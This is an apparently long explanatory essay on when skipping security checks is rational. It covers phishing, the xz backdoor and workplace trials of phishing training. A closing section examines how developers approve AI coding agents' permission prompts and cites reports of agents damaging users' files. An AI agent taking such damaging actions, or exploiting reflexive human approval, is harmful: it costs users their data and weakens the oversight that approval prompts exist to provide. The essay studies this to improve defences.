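Finally, people are more likely to heed a warning if they can still do what they set out to do. The students in the phone experiment could reject a risky app and choose another from the same list, which may be one reason they rejected so many at first. Someone who receives a warning about an invoice still has to pay the supplier. If the warning is only that the email may be dangerous, that person has to choose between taking the risk and leaving the job unfinished. The warning would be more useful if it also included the supplier's phone number from the company's own records, so that the person could check the invoice before paying.

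## Is it a mistake to assume that the next interaction is safe?

Phoning a supplier to confirm an invoice takes about five minutes, and nearly every invoice is genuine, so an employee who checked them all would rarely find a fake. Skipping a check can therefore be a sensible way to save time, which may explain some of what looks like carelessness.

### The case for ignoring security advice

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes the best-known argument of this kind, that people who reject security advice are acting rationally. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

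One of Herley's examples is the advice to read web addresses carefully in order to spot phishing sites. He used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year, and supposed that each victim spends ten hours sorting out the damage. Averaged over all users, that is 2.2 minutes a year:

0.0037 × 10 hours × 60 = 2.22 minutes

Reading addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times the average time lost to attacks. Even if the habit prevented every attack, it would save time only if it took less than about a third of a second a day.

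Herley also valued the time of 180 million American internet users at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. At that rate, a minute a day from each of them costs $15.9 billion a year. The time phishing victims spent cleaning up was worth $96 million, and direct losses from phishing were an estimated $60 million, or 33 cents per user.

Users did not even bear most of those direct losses. American rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised bank transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days, even if the customer had been careless, and several large banks promised to refund everything. (These rules wouldn't help a company whose employee is tricked into authorising a payment to a criminal.)

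Herley complained that the people who give security advice treat users' time as if it had no value, though he accepted that much of the advice brings some benefit and did not want people to ignore security policies. One official American list contained 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) describes the related idea of a "compliance budget", a limit on how many instructions people and organisations can follow. Effort spent on a useless rule may leave less for a useful one.

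### Replies to Herley

The security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed the argument in his blog post *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), but some readers disagreed. One commented that phishing would become more profitable, and so more common, if nobody taught people to check addresses. This is a serious gap in Herley's calculation, because his 0.37% comes from a population in which some people were already checking, and the rate could rise if they stopped.

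Another reader made up figures for a small business with 1,000 online customers. If each customer spends half an hour a year on security, their time is worth $7,500 in total, while a breach might cost the business $20,000 or close it down. A third reader replied that the customers would be spending their time to prevent a loss that falls on the business, so they still have little reason to make the effort.

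The factor of 164 also depends on the assumption that people spend a minute a day checking addresses. Someone who checks only before typing a password into a page they opened from an email might need five seconds a week, or about four minutes a year. That is close to break-even on Herley's figures if we include the 33 cents.

Losses have grown since 2009. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts losses reported to the FBI in 2025 at $20.9 billion, more than the $15.9 billion that Herley estimated it would cost for users to spend a minute a day reading web addresses. But reading web addresses would do little to prevent many of these crimes. IC3, the FBI centre that collects the reports, attributes $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier to request a payment.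 The $3 billion is 50 times Herley's figure for phishing, though business email compromise is a different crime and its losses fall mainly on organisations. It is still only about a fifth of his $15.9 billion estimate.

A company can also buy protection that takes none of its employees' time. A 2009 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog describes a company that received over 300 million spam messages a month and paid about $50,000 a month to filter them. If employees earning $14 an hour had spent two seconds deleting each message, the lost time would have cost about $2.3 million a month.

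### When a check is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance of an attack, L is the loss it would cause, d is the chance that checking catches it, and c is the cost of checking. Herley's standard for security advice is the same rule applied to a year of advice, with p × d as the fall in a user's chance of becoming a victim.

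Suppose one email in 10,000 is an attack, checking catches half of all attacks, and the reader's time is worth $30 an hour. If an attack would cost $500, a check is worth

1/10,000 × $500 × 0.5 = $0.025

which pays for three seconds. That is enough for a glance at the sender's address but not for a phone call. If an attack would cost the reader's employer $500,000, a check is worth $25, or 50 minutes.

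Fifty minutes is the most that such a check could be worth. The rule doesn't require an employee to spend that long on each of 117 emails a day, which would be impossible. A five-minute phone call may catch just as many attacks, and few emails could lead to a loss of that size. An employee can phone about the ones that request a large payment or give new bank details, and glance at the rest.

The glance also shows which emails need a closer look. The mismatched sender's address described earlier is twenty times as common in attacks as in genuine emails, so it raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. A one-minute check is then worthwhile, even if only $500 is at stake.

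Whether it is a mistake depends on whose loss counts. If the employer would bear the whole $500,000, the worker's own loss, L, may be close to zero. One of Schneier's readers imagined two equally skilled employees, one who protects sensitive data and one who cuts corners and gets more done. As long as nothing goes wrong, the one who cuts corners gets promoted.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested how well people follow a rule like this when they know the odds. They gave online workers accounts at an imitation bank, each holding up to $5 of real money. Participants knew the chance that the researchers' software would "hack" their account and take the money, and they could reduce this risk by entering a code from their phone at each login. If the risk was 1% and the code prevented half of the hacks, the protection was worth 2.5 cents, or 18 seconds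 of work at the $4.97 an hour the researchers estimated such workers earned.

Of the 125 people who finished the first round, 48% made the choice that paid best. In the second round, 58% of the remaining 107 did. They chose worst when the risk was lowest, with 67% using the code in the first round and 54% in the second, although it never paid to do so. However, these participants read the odds, so the result doesn't show that office workers, who learn from experience, check too much.

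Redmiles and colleagues also estimated the effect of offering such codes on Amazon's marketplace for online work, using risks they had chosen fairly arbitrarily. The cost would exceed the benefit by $126 a week per 1,000 workers if everyone used the codes, but the benefit would exceed the cost by $96 if only those with enough to lose used them. The estimate supports Herley's view that blanket advice can do more harm than good, but not the stronger view that people should ignore it all.

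### How many misses are too many?

A reader who does look at an email still needs a criterion for calling it an attack. In the notation that Lynn and colleagues use for the payoffs, the best one is the point at which the evidence is β* times as likely to come from an attack as from a genuine email:

β* = [(1 − α) ÷ α] × [(j − a) ÷ (h − m)]

Here α is the base rate of attacks, j − a is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection, and h − m is how much worse a miss is than a hit. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates the best criterion from the same quantities.

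The table shows the formula's results for a reader with a sensitivity of 2.6, like the worker in the first example, assuming that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Share of emails that are attacks | β* | Attacks missed | Genuine emails wrongly stopped | Missed attacks per 100,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 68% | 53 |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 96 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 34% | 1.4% | 34 |
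| 0.01% | 100 | 68% | 0.1% | 7 |

When one email in 10,000 is an attack, a reader who makes the best possible decisions still misses about two thirds of attacks. If this reader instead used the criterion that is best when 1% of emails are attacks, then among 100,000 emails, ten of them attacks, they would catch about six more attacks but stop about 9,600 more genuine emails. If missing an attack is as bad as 100 false alarms, catching those six attacks justifies only about 600 false alarms.

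The best criterion misses fewer attacks when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad, the best criterion would again miss only 10% of attacks, even if only one interaction in 10,000 were an attack.

Some of the extra misses that researchers find when targets are rare may therefore be the right response to rarity. People can still respond too strongly, as they did in the button experiment with hidden charges.

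Office workers seldom know how common attacks are, so they can't calculate the best criterion and have to judge partly from their own record.

### What does a safe record prove?

Suppose a worker has opened n emails, of which s were attacks. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the chance that the next case will be an event of a given kind, for someone who begins by treating every possible rate as equally likely. The answer, known as the rule of succession, is

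(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If there have been no attacks, this is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which gets smaller with every safe email but never reaches zero.

The "rule of three" gives an upper limit instead of a best guess. If the true rate of attacks is p, the chance of n safe emails in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

If the rate were higher than this, a safe run that long would happen less than 5% of the time.

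| Safe emails in a row | Estimated chance that the next is an attack | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 202 | 1 in 67 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 3,002 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 (about a year's email) | 1 in 30,002 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even after 200 safe emails, the rate of attacks could still be 1.5%. At that rate, a possible loss of $500 would justify a check of seven and a half minutes if a worker's time is worth $1 a minute. But few people start out knowing nothing about the rate. If a worker has reason to expect one attack in 1,000 emails, and gives that expectation as much weight as 1,000 emails of experience, 200 safe emails lower the estimate only to 1 in 1,200.

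When an attack could cause a very large loss, no realistic record of safe interactions is long enough to justify skipping a cheap check. At $30 an hour, a five-minute phone call to verify a payment request costs $2.50. If the call catches half of all attacks and an attack would cost $500,000, it is worth making unless fewer than one request in 100,000 is an attack. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 requests without an attack to show that the rate is that low. An employee who handles ten requests each working day would need about 120 years to see that many.

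Both rules assume that the chance of an attack is the same each time. They also assume that the worker would have recognised an attack, although many victims never do. Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, but added that someone who understood why it rises could be far more confident than the count alone would suggest. Similarly, someone who knew that the record was safe only because an opponent was waiting might be less confident than the count would suggest.

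### An opponent who waits

An attacker who behaves perfectly until the right moment has the same record up to then as an honest person. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds unchanged, so the record doesn't help tell the two apart, however long it is.

Checking contributors' past behavior can still expose less patient attackers. Suppose 100,000 people start contributing to software projects, and 100 of them are attackers. Ninety are impatient, with a 10% chance of attacking at each contribution, and ten wait until they control a release. After 50 contributions each, we would expect fewer than one of the impatient attackers to have a clean record, but all ten patient ones would still have one. The chance that a contributor with a clean record is an attacker has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If the project then gives one of these contributors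 enough control to do 100 times as much damage, the expected damage is about ten times what it was at the start.

XZ Utils is free file-compression software included in most versions of Linux. For years it depended on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first change in October 2021, and then many useful ones. In 2022 several accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the project to someone else. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and began publishing releases in March 2023.

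In February 2024, almost 28 months after first contributing to the project, Jia Tan hid a backdoor among its test files. On some Linux systems, it would have let the attacker run commands remotely without logging in.

Some of the 2023 changes look suspicious in hindsight but could have been innocent. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports no known malicious content in the first contributions, and according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), most of the seemingly legitimate ones are still in the source code. Jia Tan was a useful contributor, and that made the attack possible.

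Being a maintainer also helped the attacker hide the backdoor. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) explains that the build script that inserted it was in the release packages but not in the project's public code repository. Small differences between the two were normal, so this one did not stand out.

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on database software, noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power. He investigated and found the backdoor before the affected versions had spread widely. Przymus and Durieux credit the discovery partly to luck. Freund was examining how the software behaved, so the discovery didn't depend on anyone doubting Jia Tan.

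At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), one participant said they assume any code contribution could be malicious, and others agreed. Reviewing every contribution equally closely would take a lot of work. Under the checking rule, reviewers would base their effort on what a change could do. A spelling correction needs little review whoever sends it, while a change to how the project builds its releases needs a second reviewer even when it comes from the most trusted maintainer.

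### Most attackers don't wait

Few criminals would spend more than two years on one target. Herley cites a spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and made $2,731 in sales, which is less than a thousandth of a cent per message. The sender could not afford to study each recipient and wait for the best moment. The timing of untargeted attacks doesn't depend on how relaxed a particular worker has become, so a long safe record gives some useful information about how often attacks get past the filter.

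That information can go out of date when criminals start a new campaign or find a way around the filter. It also contains little about the rare attacker who chooses a particular target, and whose attack may do the most damage. Such attacks could become more common if waiting takes attackers less effort. Przymus and Durieux warn that increasing automation in software engineering could make attacks as complex and demanding as the one on xz easier to carry out.

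### Reasonable economy or error?

Whether skipping a check is reasonable depends mainly on who bears the loss, whether the loss is reversible, and whether an opponent can choose when to attack.

| Decision | Who bears the loss? | Is it reversible? | Can an opponent choose the moment? | Is skipping the check reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in to a free news site, with a password used nowhere else, without reading the address | The user | Yes, by changing the password | Seldom worth the trouble | Usually |
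| Paying an invoice with new bank details without phoning the supplier | The employer | Often not | Yes, by waiting until a real payment is due | No |
| Installing a trusted maintainer's release on thousands of computers without an independent review | Everyone who relies on those computers | Only in part | Yes, as with xz | No |

A person can learn from the occasional mistake when the loss is small and reversible, but an irreversible loss may be too large for that, so the check has to come before the interaction. If an opponent can choose when to attack, a record of safe interactions is a poor reason to skip a check on anything that could do serious damage.

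Skipping a check can be reasonable for a worker but a mistake for the organisation when the organisation bears the loss. A worker who doesn't phone the supplier because only the employer would lose money may have judged the odds correctly, so telling them how common attacks are would probably change little.

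## Can training, practice attacks or rewards correct the pattern?

Workers seldom bear the consequences of the attacks they miss, and most encounter too few attacks to learn from them. Employers can give staff more experience by sending them practice attacks, which are imitation phishing emails. Someone who clicks the link usually lands on a web page that explains the mistake and gives advice, an approach known as embedded training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, describe a multi-billion-dollar industry that sells this service.

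Practice attacks could help because they make attacks a larger share of what workers experience and reveal to workers mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Making attacks less rare

The office worker in the first example receives about 29 attacks a year among some 29,000 emails. One practice attack a month raises the number to 41. A worker who chose like the naive sampler, by recalling up to nine past emails, would then check about one email in 140 instead of one in 200. The employer would have to send about 39 practice attacks every working day for phishing to make up a quarter of the worker's email.

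Practice attacks have a larger effect when an inbox is very safe. By Proofpoint's count, filters miss about one attack per person every two to four years, so monthly practice attacks would outnumber real ones by at least 24 to 1. But workers would then learn what phishing looks like almost entirely from their employer's imitations, which may not resemble the next real attack.

Feedback may matter more than the number of attacks, because a worker can learn of a practice attack within seconds but may never find out about a real one.

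Airports use a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns that the threat was artificial and whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see more threats than passengers carry.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, whose baggage searches demonstrated the prevalence effect, have tested the principle behind this. In 2007 they reported that short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. In 2013 they published a study of 125 newly trained American airport screeners who searched simulated bags. In the early sets, no more than 5% of the bags contained a threat. In the next set half did, and the screeners received feedback. In the last set threats were rare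 again, but the screeners did better than in the early sets and were more willing to call something a threat.

The final set came right after the burst of practice, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. It also tested a separate practice session rather than artificial threats scattered through a normal shift. But threat image projection has one clear advantage over practice phishing, because screeners are already looking for threats when the artificial one appears.

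### What practice changes in the laboratory

In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) trained people on sets of emails in which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. They tested people before and after training on emails of which 20% were phishing. The share of phishing in training changed how readily people called later emails phishing. People learned to tell phishing from legitimate emails better when they received a detailed explanation than when they were only told whether they were right.

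A follow-up, *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?* (Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez, 2024), reports two experiments in which each person trained on 40 emails. In one, 296 people earned a point for each correct answer. In the other, 297 people also lost a point for each wrong answer.

The share of phishing in training again had no significant effect on sensitivity (p = 0.28), but a large effect on the criterion. People who trained on 50% or 75% phishing needed less evidence afterwards to call an email phishing, while those who trained on 25% needed slightly more. The first two groups also became more confident in their answers, even though they did not become significantly better than the third group at telling phishing from legitimate emails.

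Penalties made no significant difference. This may be because the best criterion depends on the ratio between what people lose for a miss and what they lose for a false alarm, and the penalties didn't change that ratio. Either error left people one point worse off than a correct answer without penalties and two points worse off with them, so they had more at stake but no reason to change their criterion. An employer who wants fewer misses would have to make people lose more for a miss than for a false alarm.

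A lower criterion catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Suppose training moved the worker in the first example from demanding strong evidence to treating every email with a mismatched sender address as an attack. The worker would catch about 14 more attacks a year and stop about 1,100 more genuine emails, or roughly 80 for each extra attack caught. That is worthwhile only if missing an attack is more than about 80 times as bad as stopping a genuine email.

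The effect may not last either. The experiment took about half an hour, so the final test came soon after training. An office worker would go back to an inbox where nearly every suspicion is wrong, which should raise the criterion again.

### Large trials of embedded training

Three large workplace studies found little or no benefit from the lessons that follow a practice attack. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) describes one at a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months, the company sent eight practice attacks to each of 14,733 employees and randomly chose half of them to see a training page if they fell for one. The page explained the warning signs and offered a video and quizzes, but employees could close it at any time.

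| | No training page | Training page |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on practice attacks | 3,087 | 3,593 |
| Dangerous actions, such as entering a password | 2,155 | 2,730 |
| People who clicked at least twice | 647 | 801 |

Each half received about 59,000 practice emails, so the click rate was about 5.2% without the training page and 6.1% with it. One possible explanation is that the page made employees feel protected. In a survey, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey, so it is weak evidence about the cause, but the difference in clicks comes from a large randomised experiment.

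Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a medical centre, who received one practice attack a month for eight months in 2023. The centre randomly assigned them to five groups. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

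On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change to the holiday policy fooled 30.8%.

People completed only 24% of the training sessions. They closed the training immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on its type. The completion rate was about the same for first-time and repeat sessions, so people seem to have been uninterested from the start rather than to have grown tired of the training.

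People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later failing than those who saw one but didn't finish it. This could mean that the exercise works, or that careful people are more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation, because people who completed a page of advice did no better than those who left early. But finishing the exercise took more effort than acknowledging a page of advice, so the people who finished it may have been more conscientious. Among those who saw pages of advice, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing.

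The centre's compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either. Employees who had taken it in the previous month failed about as often as those who were overdue.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested training on 12,511 employees at an American financial technology company. The training had no significant effect on how often employees clicked on phishing emails (p = 0.45) or reported them (p = 0.42). Click rates rose from 7.0% for emails rated easy to detect on a scale from the US standards agency NIST to 15.0% for those rated hard.

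Falling for a practice attack may make people more likely to fall for the next one. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns of practice attacks sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one practice attack clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these and for earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

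They suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people. The increase largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious messages, and it was slightly larger after pages that marked the warning signs in the email. However, with only 17 campaigns, each with its own email and page, it is hard to separate the effect of a page from that of its email.

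### The Dutch ministry experiment

A trial at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs had much better results. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (2019), Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues divided 10,929 employees into four groups. One group received a practice attack in November 2015 and an email the same day explaining that it was fake. Another received three illustrated emails about what phishing is, how to recognise it and what to do. A third received both, and the control group received neither. Forty days after the first practice attack, all four groups received a new practice attack that asked for their password.

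| Group | Entered a password |
|---|---|
| Control | 22% |
| Information only | 16% |
| Practice attack only | 14% |
| Both | 13% |

The practice attack alone prevented more than a third of the password entries, and adding information made little difference. The true effect may have been larger. After the first attack, one division posted a notice that some employees had received a fake phishing email, and the notice also alerted colleagues in the control group. Excluding that division raises the estimated reduction from the practice attack from 7.8 to 11.2 percentage points.

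Baillon and colleagues point out that employees may have become more careful because they thought their employer could see who gave away a password. An employer might be happy with that result, but it would mean that employees had responded to being watched rather than learned about phishing.

### Why the results differ

The trials didn't all test the same thing.

| Trial | What the comparison group received | Who received the explanation | Result |
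|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | The same practice attacks, without a training page | Only people who fell for one | Trained group clicked more |
| Ho and colleagues | The same practice attacks, with an error message | Only people who clicked | Trained groups failed 1.7 points less often |
| Baillon and colleagues | No earlier practice attack | Everyone who was sent one | 8 points fewer gave a password |

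The first two trials measured what a training page adds to practice attacks, but they could not show whether the practice attacks themselves helped, because everyone received them. The Dutch trial compared people who had received a practice attack with people who had not, and everyone in the practice group received the explanation. At UC San Diego Health, a typical practice attack fooled about 10% of recipients, so the other 90% received no lesson that month. Many of them needed one, since 56% of employees clicked at least once during the eight months.

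The Dutch result may also be partly due to the similarity of the two emails. Both claimed to come from inside the ministry, concerned the employee's account and contained similar warning signs. Someone could have learned to distrust that kind of message without becoming better at recognising a fake invoice.

Training may help mostly by reminding people that phishing exists. Ho and colleagues describe a later trial by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), in which embedded training led to small improvements, but emails that only warned people about the consequences of failing again worked just as well. If the benefit comes from the reminder, it will probably fade as people forget it.

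*Falling and failing (to learn)* (Gonzalez-Jimenez, Capozza and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger Dutch experiment, which tested practice attacks on 33,000 employees of 670 small and medium-sized firms. The team, which included two of the researchers from the ministry trial, this time found only a short-term, inconsistent effect on clicking.

The training industry is more optimistic. Tarre (2026), in *Singapore phishing drill cuts clicks as training pays*, reports on an exercise supported by KnowBe4, which also supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health. Over five days, the organisers sent more than 8,500 phishing emails to employees of nearly 140 businesses. But a fall in clicks between two exercises doesn't by itself show that training worked. If UC San Diego Health had sent everyone the holiday email first and the login email later, the failure rate would have fallen from 31% to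 2% even if nobody had learned anything. To rule this out, a trial needs an untrained group that receives the same emails. Lain and colleagues noted in 2022 that the industry did not support its claims with results from controlled experiments.

Volunteers in early laboratory studies also did better than the employees at UC San Diego Health, but the volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on the training, while most of the employees spent less than half a minute.

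### Using employees as an alarm system

Embedded training failed at the company Lain and colleagues studied, but two other measures worked well. One was a warning at the top of the practice emails. Employees who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of these emails, while those who saw a short or detailed warning clicked on under 4%. However, the company didn't add warnings to genuine emails that looked suspicious, so there were no false alarms. Employees would probably have paid less attention to the warnings if some had been wrong.

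The other was a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees kept using it throughout the 15 months, and 68% of their reports were correct, or 79% if spam counts as correct. Software sorted the reports first, so the IT department had to judge only about 1.5 real emails a day. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 large phishing campaigns, with 28,830 emails in total.

This works because the company needs only a few people to notice. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it. About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes. If people report independently, the chance of at least one report in the first five minutes is therefore between 57% and 93%:

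1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57 and 1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 0.93

The security team can then remove the email from other inboxes and reset the passwords of anyone who has already responded. But someone may click before anyone reports the email. Rozema and Davis found that a report came first in only 36% to 55% of campaigns. Reporting also helps little against an attack on a single employee, since nobody else receives the email.

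Encouragement may help employees keep reporting suspicious emails. Those who heard that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more than those who heard only about their mistakes. Part of this difference could be due to differences between the employees rather than the feedback, because the comparison included some who had never reported a malicious email.

### Paying people to check

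A reward could also change the experience from which people learn to skip checks. In the fourth study by Roth and colleagues, 40 participants repeatedly considered a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 10 points and a 90% chance of losing 1. They could accept it, decline it, or pay to find out which choice would be better. Checking usually cost 0.2 points but sometimes 1.4.

Each participant played 100 rounds of this game and 100 rounds of each of two variations. In one variation, checking cost a fifth as much. In the other, the cost was unchanged, but checking earned a bonus of 0.4 points.

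| Version | Average gain from checking | Rounds in which checking was the best choice | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 0.5 points | None | 17.7% |
| A fifth of the cost | 0.9 points | None | 27.3% |
| Original cost, with a bonus | 0.9 points | 75% | 60% |

Checking earned the most on average in all three versions, since accepting every gamble earned only 0.1 points a round and declining every one earned nothing. But without the bonus, a person who checked could always see afterwards that guessing correctly would have earned slightly more. The bonus was larger than the usual cost, so checking was the better choice in three rounds out of four. The lower cost and the bonus were worth the same on average, but people responded much more strongly to the bonus because it usually made checking the better choice.

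Making email checks quicker has the same limitation as the lower cost. Workers still find nothing in nearly every check, so skipping it still looks better. A reward would change that only if it were worth more to the worker than the time the check takes. If a check takes 10 cents' worth of time, paying 12 cents for each one would cost about $3,500 a year for a worker who checked every email. An employer could limit the reward to emails that ask for money or passwords. Recognition might also work. Roth and colleagues mention the navigation app Waze, which gives its users points and ranks.

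Deciding what to reward is harder. In the experiment, pressing "Check" automatically revealed the better choice, but an employee who earned points for pressing a button beside an email could press it without looking at the sender. Rewarding employees for correctly reporting practice attacks would avoid this, but practice attacks are rare, so most checks would still go unrewarded.

Punishment looks less promising. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which punishing mistakes reduced people's motivation and the number of attacks they caught, even when it was combined with rewards. Ho and colleagues report that in Lain's later trial, neither compulsory training nor positive incentives made embedded training more effective.

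### When statistics reassure people

An employer might instead publish regular figures on how many employees have fallen for an attack, to inform those who haven't experienced one. But Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, found that repeated summaries can make people underweight rare events even more.

In the first experiment, 89 students pressed buttons in two areas of a screen, each with 130 buttons. A press in the safe area nearly always cost two pence. A press in the risky area usually cost one penny, but had a 1 in 200 chance of costing £2. The average loss was about the same in both areas, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout. After every second round, some students also saw a summary of the latest outcomes for all 130 buttons in each area. They chose the risky area 34% more than students who saw no summary.

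The students had more information about the rare loss, but most of it was reassuring. About half of the summaries would have shown no large loss. A typical summary that included a large loss would also have shown 129 other buttons on which taking the risk had turned out well. People took slightly less risk just after seeing a large loss, though this could have been due to chance, and two losses had no more effect than one.

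The effect was weaker in two further experiments, where summaries covered only the risky area. Choices of that area rose by 22% in one and 16% in the other, even though the risky option there was about 25% worse than the safe one. Neither result was clearly significant on its own, but the effect was significant when Yechiam and colleagues combined the two experiments.

None of these experiments involved security, but a monthly bulletin saying that 997 out of 1,000 employees had no trouble with phishing could plausibly make the next email seem safer. The Dutch ministry's information emails, which did reduce mistakes, explained how to recognise an attack and what to do about it. An account of how one colleague lost a password may be a better reminder than a percentage, though these experiments didn't test that.

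### One success may be enough

The value of these gains depends on how many victims an attacker needs. Suppose a phishing email fools 10% of untrained employees, and training reduces this by 1.7 percentage points, the average difference at UC San Diego Health. The table shows the chance that at least one recipient falls for the email, assuming each person decides independently. It also shows this chance for the Dutch ministry, based on the share of employees who entered a password with and without an earlier practice attack.

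| Employees who receive the email | Untrained (10% fall for it) | Trained (8.3%) | Ministry, no practice (22%) | Ministry, after practice (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% | 22% | 14% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% | 71% | 53% |
| 20 | 88% | 82% | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Even the Dutch improvement makes almost no difference against an attacker who emails 100 people and needs one password. That attacker's chance of success stays below 50% only if fewer than 0.7% of employees fall for the email. The least convincing message at UC San Diego Health fooled 1.8%.

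If every stolen password does separate damage, the same improvement is valuable. Baillon and colleagues estimate that one practice attack for everyone at the ministry could prevent the theft of about 800 passwords. If the result carried over to attacks that single out one employee, that employee's risk would also fall from 22% to 14%.

The ministry measured its benefit after 40 days, and the larger Dutch experiment found no reliable effect over several months. Repeating the practice might renew the benefit, but these trials don't show that it would. Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably get more from technical protection, such as logins that can't be phished.

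## How well do people check the actions of AI agents?

Phishing training tries to get people to check messages that look like all the others. Many AI agents, by contrast, stop before an action and wait for the user to approve it, which makes it obvious when the user has a decision to make.

### How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes, changes and runs software. One example is Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic. In Manual mode, it asks the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

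Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout page. The agent asks to run the shop's tests, edit a file, run the tests again, download a missing component and edit a second file, and work stops after each request until the developer answers. All five requests are harmless, and so are nearly all later ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of such decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, they will see a dangerous one about every two working weeks.

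The agent's requests are much like the emails in the office worker's inbox: there are many of them, hardly any are harmful, and they arrive in the middle of other work. The developer may be even less suspicious than the office worker, because the requests come from software carrying out the developer's own instructions. Approving a request also gets the job moving again, while refusing means working out what the agent should do instead.

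Approval prompts often give people little information about what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files (some reports involved both). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in that script, so a developer could read the prompt carefully and still not know what the command would do.

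### What the approval rate shows

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click through by reflex. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave an approval rate of 93%.

People may well check agents' actions carefully, but we can't tell from the approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests for approval, ten of them dangerous. A careful user refuses those ten, plus 290 harmless ones that would take the work in the wrong direction. A careless user approves all ten dangerous requests and refuses 300 harmless ones. Both users approve 97% of requests. Someone who refused only the dangerous requests would approve 99.9%.

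Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users rejected 39% of plans, so people do push back on the agent when they disagree. But a plan sets out a whole approach, which gives them far more to object to than a single command does. Many of those users were probably asking for a better plan, not stopping a dangerous one.

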